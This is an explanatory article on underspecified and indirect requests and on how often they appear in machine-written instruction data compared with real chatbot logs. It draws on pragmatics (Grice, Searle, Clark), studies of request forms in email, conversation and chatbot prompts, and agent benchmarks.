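# Underspecified and Indirect User Requests in Synthetic Instruction Data

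## What are underspecified and indirect requests, and what is synthetic instruction data?

An underspecified request leaves out information needed for a good response. An indirect request asks for something in the form of a question or a statement. People make both kinds constantly, to one another and to chatbots. According to the review of earlier work in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language. Synthetic instruction data is training material with requests written by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use this data to teach other language models to do what people ask.

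People typing to a chatbot know their own situation and tend to leave much of it out. A model writing synthetic requests isn't in any such situation, and may well spell out more than a person would. If so, models trained on those requests see too few of the underspecified ones they will later get from users. Checking this requires counting underspecified requests, and the counts depend on definitions, because researchers use the same terms for different things.

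### Indirect, incomplete, ambiguous

"Could you translate this sentence into French?" is an indirect request. Its literal form is a question about ability, but the user wants a translation. It is also complete, because a translator who has the sentence needs nothing more. "Write a cover letter" is a direct command, but it omits the job, the employer and all information about the applicant. "Email Anna and Ben's manager that Friday's meeting is off" is also a direct command and omits nothing, but it has two readings. The email could be meant for a manager whom Anna and Ben share, or for two people, Anna herself and Ben's manager.

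So the three properties vary separately, and they also combine:

| Request | Indirect form | Missing information | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Translate this sentence into French." | no | no | no |
| "Could you translate this sentence into French?" | yes | no | no |
| "Write a cover letter." | no | yes | no |
| "Email Anna and Ben's manager that Friday's meeting is off." | no | no | yes |
| "I still don't have a cover letter." | yes | yes | no |
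| "Could you email Anna and Ben's manager about the meeting?" | yes | yes | yes |

Indirect requests differ in how much the hearer must infer. A conventionally indirect request uses a stock form, such as "Could you...", that hearers recognise at once. A hint, such as "It is cold in here", has no stock form, so the hearer must infer its point from the situation. Anyone counting indirect requests can find most stock forms with a simple text search, but cannot find hints with any text search.

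Hints work by implicature, which is what a speaker means beyond what the words literally say. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks whether Barb is going to Paul's party, and she answers "I have to work", meaning no. The philosopher H. P. Grice, who coined the term, applied it only to what a speaker conveys by making a statement. By that definition, "It is cold in here" can carry an implicature but "Could you close the window?" cannot, although the encyclopedia adds that the two are alike in many ways.

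The literature is least consistent about how to separate missing information from ambiguity. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents (models that carry out work in many steps with software tools), treats "underspecification" as one of two types of ambiguity. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), a study of question answering, does the opposite and classifies ambiguous words and ambiguous references as "underspecified". "The championship" in its title could mean any of several competitions, so a reader can say either that the phrase is ambiguous or that the name of the competition is missing.

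Separating ambiguous requests from underspecified ones is useful, although one could consistently argue that every ambiguous request is underspecified because it doesn't state which reading the user intends. According to *LHAW*, each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a different but potentially complete answer, whereas a request with critical information missing has no solution until someone supplies it. A user can settle the Anna-and-Ben email by picking one of two readings, but has no such set of options for "Write a cover letter."

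Experimental evidence also supports treating ambiguous and missing information separately. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 agent tasks: one fully specified, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, for instance, the goal is a precise line count in the full version and a suitable summary in the ambiguous-goal version. The missing-goal version identifies the file but not what to produce. Averaged over 20 combinations of model and agent software, missing information lowered the success rate more than ambiguity did, for goals, context and constraints alike.

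*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines underspecification exactly, but only for missing information. In this definition, a task consists of a set of variables, some with known values, together with rules that link them and a target variable that the user wants to know. The task is underspecified when the known values and the rules leave more than one possible value for the target. For example, an animal known only to swim might be a penguin or a dolphin. The degree of underspecification, k, is the size of the smallest set of further variables whose values would determine the target, whatever those values turned out to be. If the candidates are shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle, k is 3 because identifying the animal may require asking about gills, eggs and feathers, although a "yes" on gills would be enough.

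This works for puzzles, sums and diagnostic charts, which have a finite list of variables and one right answer. A cover letter has no fixed list of relevant facts or single correct text. For requests like that, deciding what counts as "information on which a good response depends" takes judgement, and careful people can disagree.

### What a reader can fill in

Much of what people leave out of a request does no harm. A recoverable omission is missing information that a competent reader could infer from the wording, the situation or common knowledge. For example, anyone asked to write a cover letter can infer that it accompanies a job application and should be professional and short, but they can't infer which job it is for. A good assistant infers the recoverable details without asking. For the rest, it can write a draft with visible gaps or ask a clarifying question, which is a question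 meant to find out what the user wants before or while answering.

Whether a request's missing details are recoverable depends on its context. "Write a cover letter" is nearly complete if the user pasted in a CV and a job advert two messages earlier. Someone who labels requests without the preceding conversation will therefore find more missing information than the assistant faced.

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, sort omissions by what the speaker has in mind. The speaker may want a definite outcome and rely on shared knowledge to convey it. The speaker may instead delegate, as when a manager tells an engineer to handle a deployment and trusts the engineer's judgement, though some choices would still be unacceptable. The speaker may also have latent preferences, which they discover only on seeing a draft. Finally, the speaker may not care which of several results they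 get.

A request does not count as underspecified if the user is truly indifferent to the missing detail, because a good response does not depend on it. When a preference is latent, the detail matters but the user does not know it yet, so a clarifying question may not get a useful reply where a rough draft would. Researchers cannot always tell the four cases apart from the text of a request, because the wording can be identical. "Write me a poem about autumn" may come from someone with no further wishes or from someone who will be annoyed if it rhymes.

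Hidden constraints deserve separate treatment. A hidden constraint is a condition the response must meet that the user does not state and expects to be understood. A press officer who asks a colleague to shorten a press release assumes that the quotations will stay word for word. Wagner and colleagues build this into their formal account of a task. If M is the space of possible outputs, C_exp the set of constraints the user states and C_imp the set the user intends without stating, then the acceptable outputs are

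A = { y ∈ M : y satisfies every constraint in C_exp ∪ C_imp }.

An output that breaks a member of C_imp is a failure, even if it follows the stated words to the letter.

Such failures are hard to spot because the work looks finished. Huang and colleagues found that when the constraints in *AM-Bench* were ambiguous or missing, agents completed the task only 2.1 percentage points less often than with full instructions, but the rate at which they respected the constraints fell by 73 points. Some of that drop may come from constraints the agents had no way to know about, because the evaluator enforced the original constraints even in versions that no longer stated them. A user could not reasonably expect an agent to understand a constraint that nobody could infer.

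*LHAW* offers a rough experimental test of recoverability. It removes information from a task, runs agents on what is left, and sorts the results into "benign", "divergent" and "outcome-critical", the last meaning that agents consistently fail. The labels depend on the agents, so a gap that makes today's models fail may be benign for next year's. A model's success also doesn't prove that the missing information was recoverable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues report that on MediQ, a benchmark of medical dialogues, a 30-billion-parameter model picks the right answer in roughly 60–70% of cases from the initial, incomplete information alone. Some of those answers may come from sound inference and others from guessing what is usual, and the score does not separate them.

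### Instruction tuning and two kinds of "synthetic"

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WILDCHAT*, describe the usual way to build a chatbot in three phases. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on an instruction-tuning dataset, and optionally train it further on human preferences between responses. In the second phase, instruction tuning, the model trains on pairs of requests and responses so that it learns to do what the user asks. Many papers call this phase supervised fine-tuning.

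For a request x and a response made up of the word-pieces y₁, y₂, ..., training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, ..., yₜ₋₁),

which amounts to making each piece of the response more probable given the request and the pieces before it. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), an early open chatbot, followed this recipe and computed the loss only on the chatbot's side of the conversation. Under that set-up the model gets no practice at writing requests. The requests fix the situations in which it practises responding, so if the data contains no vague requests, the model never rehearses what to do with one. Of course the responses count as well. A thousand vague requests, each followed by a confident guess, would mostly teach guessing.

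Two types of instruction data are called synthetic. In the first type, a language model writes the requests and usually the responses too. Self-Instruct is an early example, with 82,612 machine-written pairs in the version that *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) analysed. Another is Alpaca, whose makers used an OpenAI model to expand 175 seed tasks into 52,000 instructions, according to *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In the second type, real people write the requests and a model writes only the responses. For example, *WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) took requests from a public conversation log, left them unchanged, and had more than 50 open models write new responses.

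Machine authorship can explain a shortage of hints and omissions only when a machine wrote the requests. The term "synthetic instruction data" is therefore best kept for data with machine-written requests, and "real requests and machine-written responses" for the other kind. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) made the same distinction in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, but it is easily lost. Zhu and colleagues list UltraChat among seven "human-labeled" datasets, although their own survey of earlier work places it with the machine-generated ones. Training sets also mix the kinds. Feuer and Hegde assembled a training mixture of roughly 367,000 examples, of which about two thirds are real user requests with new answers and the rest are exam questions and machine-written algebra problems.

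Four collections of human-written requests come up again and again as the point of comparison:

- WildChat is a log of 1,039,785 conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT in return for consent to publish the transcripts.
- LMSYS-Chat-1M is a log of one million conversations with 25 different models, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, gathered from April to August 2023 on their public demo and model-comparison site.
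- ShareGPT was a website where people posted their own ChatGPT conversations, and researchers use scraped copies of various sizes, such as the 90,000 conversations in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K*.
- OpenAssistant Conversations is a set of 161,443 messages for which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both the requests and the replies.

OpenAssistant is human data but not a conversation log. Its volunteers wrote requests to contribute to a dataset, often without needing the answer. WildChat has grown to 4,743,336 conversations, up to the end of July 2025. *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* lists "ambiguous requests" first in its description of the contents but doesn't give their number. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, have since collected 142,808 publicly shared conversations from five chatbots, up to October 2025.

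### What "underrepresented" means

A type of request is underrepresented in synthetic data if it makes up a smaller share of that data than of real use, with the same labels applied to both. The natural measure is a ratio:

ratio = share of the type in the synthetic set ÷ share of the type in the log.

If 40% of the requests in a log lack needed information and 10% of those in a synthetic set do, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal, and a ratio above 1 means the synthetic set has a larger share of such requests. The ratio uses shares because raw counts mostly reflect dataset size, and WildChat is now about ninety times as large as Alpaca.

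Applying the same labels to both sources is difficult. Suppose that a further 10% of requests in each source are ambiguous but lack nothing. For the same requests, the ratio is 20/50, or 0.4, if both labellers count ambiguity as underspecification. It is 10/50, or 0.2, if only the person labelling the log does so, and 20/40, or 0.5, if only the person labelling the synthetic set does. Published studies differ on whether ambiguity counts, so dividing a figure from one paper by a figure from another is risky.

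Labelling errors also matter, even when their rates are the same for both sources. If the true rates of incomplete requests are again 40% in the log and 10% in the synthetic set, a labeller that catches every incomplete request but wrongly flags one complete request in ten will flag 46% of the log and 19% of the synthetic set. These false alarms move the ratio from 0.25 to 0.41, closer to 1, and so hide part of a real gap. Small samples add noise. With 200 requests labelled from each source, an observed ratio of 0.25 is compatible with anything from about 0.16 to 0.39.

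The fairest comparison also uses only opening messages. Each Alpaca conversation is a single exchange, while those in WildChat average about two and a half, according to Zhao and colleagues. A follow-up such as "make it shorter" looks badly incomplete when read alone, and Alpaca has no follow-ups. Even with this restriction, the WildChat data represents the users of only one service, who were mostly developers and others connected to IT, according to Ai2, the institute that hosts WildChat.

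## When do people ask one another indirectly?

Linguists have a well-developed theory of how hearers interpret omissions and indirect requests, but less data on how often people ask indirectly. The data suggest that people make most requests directly and use indirect forms mainly when asking a lot of someone who is free to refuse.

### What a speaker may leave out

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the idea that conversation is normally a joint effort with a purpose that both sides accept. Under his cooperative principle, each speaker contributes what that purpose requires at that point. He sorted the more specific rules, which he called maxims, under four headings:

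- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or have no good evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity.

Grice wrote his maxims for exchanges of information and noted that they would need broadening to cover talk meant to direct other people's actions.

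The quantity maxim permits omissions because how much information an exchange "requires" depends on what the hearer already knows. According to Grice, hearers work out an unstated meaning from the words, the maxims, the context and their background knowledge. He adds that both people must have all of this available, and both must know or assume that they do. Someone who asks a colleague for "the report" can leave out its title if both know that only one report is due today.

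Grice was less sure about the maxim's rule against giving too much information, since doing so may only waste time. But he saw that extra detail can also mislead, because hearers look for a point in it. A colleague who hears "the report, the one in English" may wonder whether there is another in French.

A hearer can also learn something from a gap they cannot fill. In one of Grice's examples, two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." That is less than the question called for, so the hearer concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town. A hearer can reason similarly about a request that lacks an important detail, but cannot tell from the maxim whether the requester doesn't know the detail, doesn't care about it or expects the hearer to know it. Speakers also misjudge their hearers. Grice compared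 information to money, which people often give without knowing what the recipient will use it for.

In Grice's most familiar example, a man standing by a stranded car says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. Grice analysed the answer, which would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell. The driver's remark also needs interpreting, because he hints that he wants help but doesn't ask for it.

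### From a question to a request

The philosopher John Searle took up this second problem in 1975. In *Indirect speech acts* he begins with the simple case, in which speakers mean exactly what they say, and contrasts it with hints, irony and metaphor, in which the speaker's meaning and the sentence's meaning come apart. His account of requests relies on the conditions that a request has to meet. The lecture notes in the University of Mosul's *Pragmatics Indirect Speech Acts PHD* (2025) list four of them:

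- The hearer is able to do the act.
- The speaker wants the hearer to do it.
- The speaker is talking about a future act of the hearer.
- The utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it.

Each standard form of indirect request concerns one of these conditions. The speaker can ask about the hearer's ability ("Can you pass the salt?"), state a wish ("I'd like you to pass the salt"), or ask about the future act ("Will you pass the salt?"). People don't ask for the salt by saying "Is the salt white?", which concerns none of these conditions.

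The hearer still has to get from the question to the request. One early proposal was a rule that simply converts questions of this kind into requests. The University of Pennsylvania's *Speech Acts and Goal Directed Dialogue*, a set of course notes, contrasts that rule with Searle's approach, in which the hearer works out the speaker's plan. In the University of Pennsylvania version, the hearer's reasoning has nine steps:

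1. The speaker has asked whether I am able to pass the salt.
2. I am able to.
3. The speaker must know this already.
4. So the speaker must have another motive for asking.
5. Nobody can pass the salt without being able to.
6. The speaker has a plan in which I actually pass it.
7. If I pass it, the speaker will have the salt.
8. Having the salt is the speaker's goal.
9. So this is a request to pass the salt.

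The third step depends on shared knowledge. A physiotherapist who asks a patient with an injured shoulder "Can you reach the salt?" may be asking whether the patient can reach that far, rather than requesting the salt.

### How 950 merchants answered

In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, Clark (1979) tested how hearers deal with the literal and indirect meanings of a request. In five experiments, a caller telephoned 950 merchants in the San Francisco area and made a scripted request to each. The merchants could answer the literal question, give the information the caller indirectly requested, or do both. The table shows the percentage of merchants who responded in each way to some of the requests. A few merchants gave other replies, and the three credit-card rows cover only restaurants that could truthfully say yes.

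| Request | Literal answer only | Both | Information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| "Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight?" | 0 | 23 | 70 |
| "Do you close before seven tonight?" | 13 | 57 | 27 |
| "Can you tell me what the interest is...?" | 0 | 16 | 84 |
| "Are you able to tell me what the interest is...?" | 4 | 30 | 64 |
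| "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" (or $6) | 22 | 31 | 46 |
| "Do you accept Master Charge cards?" | 94 | 6 | 0 |
| "Do you accept credit cards?" | 44 | 38 | 16 |
| "Do you accept any kinds of credit cards?" | 10 | 56 | 33 |

Clark explains these patterns with two probabilities that a hearer estimates. Let q be the probability that the speaker seriously wants an answer to the literal question, and r the probability that the speaker is also making the indirect request. In Clark's preferred model, the hearer answers the literal question with probability q and, having answered it, goes on to the request with probability r. A hearer who skips the literal question always responds to the request. The three outcomes then have these probabilities:

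- literal answer only: q(1 − r)
- both: qr
- information only: 1 − q

For "Do you close before seven tonight?", q is (13 + 57)/97, or 0.72, and r is 57/(13 + 57), or 0.81. For "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?", q is zero, because no merchant said yes.

Clark looked at eight requests with the stock openings "Can you tell me" or "Could you tell me", from these experiments and related ones, and found that all but one of 363 people took them as requests. "Can you" and "Are you able to" have the same literal meaning, and Searle's nine steps apply equally to both, yet about twice as many bank clerks answered the literal question when the caller said "Are you able to". So hearers rely on knowing which phrases people customarily use for asking, as well as on inference.

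When a request had no stock form, merchants had to work out why the caller was asking. The credit-card questions differ only in how they name the cards. A caller who asks about Master Charge probably owns that card and needs only a yes or a no, while one who asks about "any kinds of credit cards" probably owns several and needs the list. Merchants responded accordingly, and some also thought ahead. Of the restaurateurs who had to say no to one of the two general credit-card questions, 38% volunteered that they took personal cheques.

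Clark's records of interruptions help to separate confusion over indirect wording from confusion over content. In the first experiment, merchants stopped to check what the caller meant on 14% and 17% of calls for the two requests without a stock form, and never for the others. In the second experiment, the content mattered far more. Merchants interrupted to check 14% of the time when the caller said "Could you tell me the time you close tonight?" and 59% of the time when she used the same form to ask the price of a bottle of whiskey. They needed to know the brand and size of the bottle, and whether she was asking for the price or asking if they stocked it. When she asked the price in a less conventional way, the figure rose only to 62%.

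### Politeness and the cost of asking

"Could you tell me what time you close?" is longer than "What time do you close?" and gets the same information. The usual explanation for the extra words is politeness, and the best-known theory of it is Brown and Levinson's. *Polite responses to polite requests* (Clark and Schunk, 1980) summarises the theory, which builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the positive social value that people claim for themselves. According to the theory, people want others to approve of them and not to impose on them. Any request imposes, so it threatens the hearer's face, and speakers are polite to the extent that they reduce the threat or add to the hearer's standing. An indirect request can reduce the threat by giving the hearer an acceptable way to refuse. In Clark's example, a friend who is asked "Can you loan me $100?" and is unwilling can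 reply that he doesn't have that much at the moment.

Clark and Schunk tested a version of the theory on 30 students, who rated 54 requests for information from 1 (very polite) to 7 (very impolite). The requests came in 18 forms, and the researchers had predicted the order of politeness from how much each literal meaning would benefit or burden the hearer. Requests that literally asked permission, such as "May I ask you where Jordan Hall is?", averaged 2.16. Questions about ability averaged 3.85, and "Shouldn't you tell me...?" was rated least polite, at 5.77, so an indirect request can be quite rude. The experiment cannot show whether indirect requests are more polite than commands, because all 18 forms were yes-or-no questions.

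If politeness is the main reason for asking indirectly, the proportion of indirect requests should rise with the size of the favour and fall when the hearer has little reason to mind. The proportion need not be high overall.

### How often people really ask indirectly

Studies of real emails, conversations and fictional dialogue don't support the common belief that people tend to make requests indirectly and generally avoid imperatives such as "Tell me the time". Clark and Schunk open their paper with this belief.

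Leopold (2015), in *Request Strategies in Professional E-mail Correspondence*, found 450 requests in 205 emails she collected from native English speakers working in the United States. She classified the requests using the three levels in Blum-Kulka, House and Kasper's (1989) scheme: direct, conventionally indirect and non-conventionally indirect (hints).

| Level | Form | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
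| Direct | imperative | "Please share this with the team" | 155 |
| Direct | question asking for information | "What would you recommend?" | 57 |
| Direct | statement of a want, need or expectation | "We also need a new draft contract" | 55 |
| Direct | other direct forms | "I am requesting 4 vacation days" | 55 |
| Conventionally indirect | question about ability, willingness or possibility | "Could you process this course request?" | 81 |
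| Conventionally indirect | statement about the same | "I would appreciate if you could communicate this to the committee" | 32 |
| Hint | no stock form | a remark that work can start once the recipient returns a signed letter | 15 |

In total, 322 requests were direct and 128 indirect, or about 2.5 to 1. This ratio depends on the classification scheme, which counts 55 statements of wants, needs and expectations as direct. Many linguists would call a statement like "We also need a new draft contract" an indirect request. Counting all 55 as indirect lowers the ratio to about 1.5 to 1.

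Threlkeld and de Ruiter (2022), in *Assessing the Literal Force Hypothesis in Unconstrained Conversation*, labelled 1,002 utterances from eight recorded British conversations. They labelled each utterance by its grammatical form and, separately, by how the next speaker treated it, so an utterance counted as a request if somebody fulfilled or rejected it. Only 24 utterances were requests, of which 15 were imperatives, 4 were statements, 3 were questions and 2 were fragments. With so few requests, the true share of imperatives could be anywhere from about 43% to 79%. The method also misses some hints. If a speaker meant "It is cold in here" as a request but nobody treated it as one, it would be labelled a statement.

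Fictional dialogue favours commands most strongly. Takahashi (2014), in *A Usage-Based Analysis of Indirect Directives in English (1)*, reports that imperatives were about 15 times as frequent as indirect directives (a directive is any utterance meant to get someone to do something) in four stories. Of the 1,774 imperatives, 133 use "let's" and 98 use "look", which often ask for little or nothing. Excluding these, the ratio is still about 13 to 1. Novelists invent their dialogue and may prefer short, forceful lines.

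These studies define "direct" differently, but we can roughly compare them by the ratio of imperatives to requests phrased as questions or statements, leaving out plain questions that ask for information. This ratio is about 15 in fiction, about 2 in British conversation (15 to 7) and 0.85 in workplace email (155 to 183). Email writers thus used slightly fewer imperatives than indirect forms, but they still made most of their requests directly if we also count direct questions and the other direct forms.

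### Why the figures differ so much

Whether people ask indirectly depends partly on how much they are asking for. Takahashi derived a rule of thumb from the fictional data that speakers avoid using a plain imperative to ask for something that benefits themselves when the act would be a large burden on the hearer and the hearer has little obligation to do it, unless the matter is urgent. Leopold's emails fit this rule well. Of the requests to keep in touch, typically worded as "let me know", 93% were direct, while 47% of the requests for permission were indirect. Writers also often softened their imperatives, using "please" in 105 of the 155.

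The setting also affects the figures, because it can make the purpose of an utterance clear before anyone speaks. Clark gives the example of a passenger who gets into a taxi and says only "Grand Central Station". The driver understands, but a stranger stopped on a busy street would be baffled. Threlkeld and de Ruiter found their few indirect requests in similar settings. Statements used as requests came up in shopping and at meals, and questions used as requests came up in sales. They also cite earlier work on information-seeking dialogues, in which as many as 50% of speech acts were indirect. That figure covers every kind of indirect speech act, including questions worded as statements, so it is not a rate for requests. Still, it suggests that people can safely be indirect when the hearer's role is to help.

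The relationship between the two people also matters. Brown and Levinson expected more indirect requests between people who are socially distant, but Leopold found the reverse. In her sample, 35% of requests to close contacts were indirect, compared with 21% of requests to formal professional contacts. However, the 35% figure comes from only 31 requests, and women wrote 81% of those. Women in her sample asked indirectly more often than men. Writers also softened their requests least when writing to close contacts.

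Email doesn't convey tone of voice, and the writer can't see from the reader's face whether a hint has worked. That may be why only 15 of the 450 requests were hints. Leopold also asked each volunteer for a "well-written, professional" email, so her sample is probably more carefully worded than ordinary email. When a student on a university campus asked 61 others for the time in person, using "Can you tell me...", 31 of them said yes as well as giving the time. Clark attributes this to the greater courtesy people feel they owe someone in front of them.

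Conversations with chatbots differ from all these settings. The user types, as in an email, but the recipient's only role is to help, and it has no obvious face to protect.

### What a single message leaves out

Researchers in conversation analysis, who study recordings of talk turn by turn, object to classifying sentences one at a time. *Presequences and Indirection* (Schegloff, 1988) describes a mother who mentions a meeting and asks her son Russ, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" Speech act theory offers two readings of her question, a literal question about what Russ knows and an indirect request for the names. Russ instead thought she was leading up to an announcement, so he answered "Who". He realised that she was asking him only when she said she didn't know, and he then listed several people. The same thing happened in Schegloff's other case, a telephone call about a friend's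 whereabouts.

Schegloff concludes that the theory goes wrong because its basic unit is the single utterance. In conversation, people interpret a remark by what came before it and what it seems to be leading up to. His two cases show that the theory leaves out some readings, but not how common those readings are. Both come from a collection of misunderstandings that the speakers later corrected, so the hearer's first reading was bound to be wrong.

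Walker, Drew and Local (2011), in *Responding indirectly*, argue that responding to what the questioner is after, rather than to the literal question, may be the most efficient way to answer, because people in everyday conversation often treat a bare "yes" or "no" as inadequate and press for more. Clark's merchants similarly answered "Do you close before seven tonight?" with their closing time. Walker and colleagues explain such replies by their place in the conversation rather than by the speakers' psychology. Their study concerns responses, so it supports Schegloff's general point but doesn't show how people make requests.

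The objection applies to any count of indirect requests in standalone prompts. "It's still too long" is a clear request to someone who has just handed over a draft. Comparing only opening messages is fairer in other respects, but it leaves out every request like this one. It includes only indirect requests that work without earlier conversation, mostly stock forms and hints that include their own context.

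## Do people phrase requests to machines differently?

People are blunter with chatbots than with one another, and they seem to use fewer stock questions such as "Could you...". But they still phrase many requests as statements. How they ask also depends on the setting, as an experiment with a robot waiter shows.

### Ordering from a robot waiter

Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018), in *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, tested how people make requests to a robot and what they do when it can't interpret indirect ones. Forty-nine participants each gave spoken orders to a small wheeled robot. The researchers said they were developing its language abilities, but a person in a nearby room was operating it. About half the participants ordered three courses in a simulated restaurant, where people have customary ways of asking. The others had the robot knock down three coloured towers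 of cans, a task without such customs.

In each task, the robot carried out every request for about half the participants. For the rest, it obeyed commands such as "Bring me a salad", and even the bare word "salad", but gave a scripted literal reply to anything indirect. When asked "Could you bring me a salad?", it replied, "Yes, I am able to do that. Please tell me your order." When a participant said "I need a salad", it thanked them for sharing an interesting fact.

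Indirect forms made up 52% of the 295 task-relevant utterances, and 69% of participants used at least one. The 52% gives extra weight to people who had to keep asking; the average over participants is 46%. That average differed widely between tasks, from 75% in the restaurant task to 16% in the tower task.

The size of the favour can't easily explain this difference. A waiter's job is to bring food, so by Takahashi's rule of thumb a customer could use a command. More likely, participants were following the custom of ordering with "Can I have...". Their ratings afterwards fit this explanation. They considered a direct command fully appropriate in both settings (a median of 10 out of 10), while "Could you...?" got a median of 10 in the restaurant and only 6 with the towers.

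When the robot took them literally, some participants tried another indirect form. One asked for "one water" ten times, in versions including "Can I have...", "I'll take..." and "May you please bring me...", before "My order is water" worked. That wording echoed the robot's "Please tell me your order", and the participant then used it to order cake and noodles. Sarathy, Tsuetaki and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation*, see these repeated indirect attempts as a sign that people strongly prefer to ask indirectly.

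Williams and colleagues are more cautious, because participants might have used no indirect requests if someone had told them at the start what the robot could handle. Many did adapt. For the median participant, 40% of utterances to the robot that took requests literally were indirect, compared with 100% to the other robot. The literal replies also lengthened the task from a median of four utterances to six. When asked what they would change next time, seven participants, all of whom had talked to the literal robot, said they would be more direct. One wrote, "I would speak to the robot very literally, not like a human."

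So people used their usual ways of asking with a machine that was new to them. In earlier work that Williams and colleagues cite, people giving a robot an unfamiliar task also seemed to use indirect language about as often as with another person. But these were short, spoken first encounters, whereas chatbot users type, and many have long experience with a system that accepts almost any wording.

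### Less language around the request

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Show or Tell?*, studied 211,414 requests that opened conversations in WildChat, the public log of ChatGPT use. They left out simple questions of fact, such as who the third US president was. A fine-tuned language model then assigned every word of each request to one of four parts:

- **Request content:** what the user wants the chatbot to do.
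- **Context:** supporting material, including any text the user pastes in for the chatbot to work on.
- **Role:** a part for the chatbot to play, such as a multilingual expert.
- **Expression:** everything left over, such as "Hi, can you help me to...".

"Hi, can you help me write an article about jogging?" has the same request content as "Write an article about jogging", but it adds a greeting and phrases the request as a question.

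The researchers divided two collections of requests that people made to each other in the same way, one from discussions among Wikipedia editors and one from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. The two collections were very similar. In WildChat, expressions made up a much smaller share of the text and used a less varied vocabulary. Bare commands explain part of this difference, but it remained when the researchers compared only requests with some sign of conversation, such as a greeting, "please" or "you".

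The share of expression in WildChat may be smaller because chatbot users often paste in the text they want changed, whereas a Wikipedia editor can refer a colleague to a page. "Could you summarise this?" is a whole message on its own but a tiny fraction of one that includes a 3,000-word article. Pasting would therefore lower the share even if everyone asked in the same words. It is a less convincing explanation for the narrower vocabulary.

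The checks on the labels were also limited. One person labelled or corrected the training examples, and the best reported figure, 87%, is how often two models agreed.

### Blunt, but not always direct

Recent studies find that people are rarely polite to chatbots. Shao, Zhao and colleagues analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from April and May 2026 in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026). An automated classifier labelled users as blunt in 81.5% of the conversations, meaning that they gave terse commands or unsoftened requests, and as polite in 5.6%. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), people likewise wrote to an assistant mostly in a neutral tone. By comparison, Leopold's email writers put "please" in about two thirds of their imperatives.

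A blunt request can still be indirect, as "I need this translated" is. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, counted the forms themselves in 2,000 English prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Two language models labelled the prompts and the researchers checked the labels. Leaving out greetings, thanks and the like, the percentages were as follows (a few prompts count in two rows):

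| Form | Example | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | "Translate the song." | 34.1 | 28.0 |
| Question asking for information | "Who wrote this song?" | 32.3 | 31.4 |
| Statement | "I need this song translated." | 17.6 | 19.8 |
| Question asking for a task | "Can you translate this song?" | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| Fragment | "Translation into French." | 4.3 | 9.0 |
| Pasted material only | the lyrics, with no instruction | 3.9 | 7.6 |

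Šekrst and Karlić classify the last four rows as indirect and report that the indirect share rose from 34.3% to 41.7%. All of that rise comes from fragments and pasted material. If only questions and statements count as indirect, the share was 26% in 2023 and 25% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts with a politeness marker fell from 16.2% to 10.9%.

By one measure, these users were no more direct than people are with one another. For every request phrased as a statement or a task question, they wrote 1.3 imperatives in 2023 and 1.1 in 2025. The ratio was about 2 in recorded British conversation and 0.85 in workplace email. But the count of statements is probably too high, because every prompt that isn't purely social is classed as a request. If a user answers the chatbot's question with "It's for my sister", that counts as an indirect request. More than half of the prompts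 were follow-ups, where such answers would occur.

Excluding questions that ask for information, stock questions like "Can you translate this?" made up 13% of requests to ChatGPT in 2023 and 8% in 2025, compared with 21% in Leopold's emails. This suggests that stock questions are rarer with chatbots than in email and are becoming rarer still, although emails and prompts ask for different things and the conversations people share may be unusual. ChatGPT also gained many users between the two years, so the fall may not reflect a change in anyone's habits.

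Most of this evidence is in English, and the results may not hold in other languages. Šekrst and Karlić point out that Japanese and Korean build levels of politeness into their grammar, so a simple label of "polite" or "not polite" would work badly for them. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examined how far users' wording converged with the chatbot's in eight languages in WildChat, and found that users adapted about as much as people do to one another. The study measured shared wording, though, so it doesn't show how often speakers of those languages ask indirectly.

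### What changes with experience

If phrasing changes with practice, the mix of requests in a log will depend on how many newcomers it contains. *Show or Tell?* studied 2,092 long-term WildChat users, who had started at least ten conversations over more than two weeks. It compared the first request of such users with their twentieth and found a shift from bare requests towards requests combined with context. For example, a newcomer might type "Write a cover letter", and later paste in a CV with the request. Bare requests remained common even at the twentieth conversation.

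Users also settled into habits of phrasing. The researchers measured how differently each user phrased consecutive requests, then repeated the measurement with the user's requests in random order. In the true order, the differences shrank steadily as users gained experience and became much smaller than in the random order.

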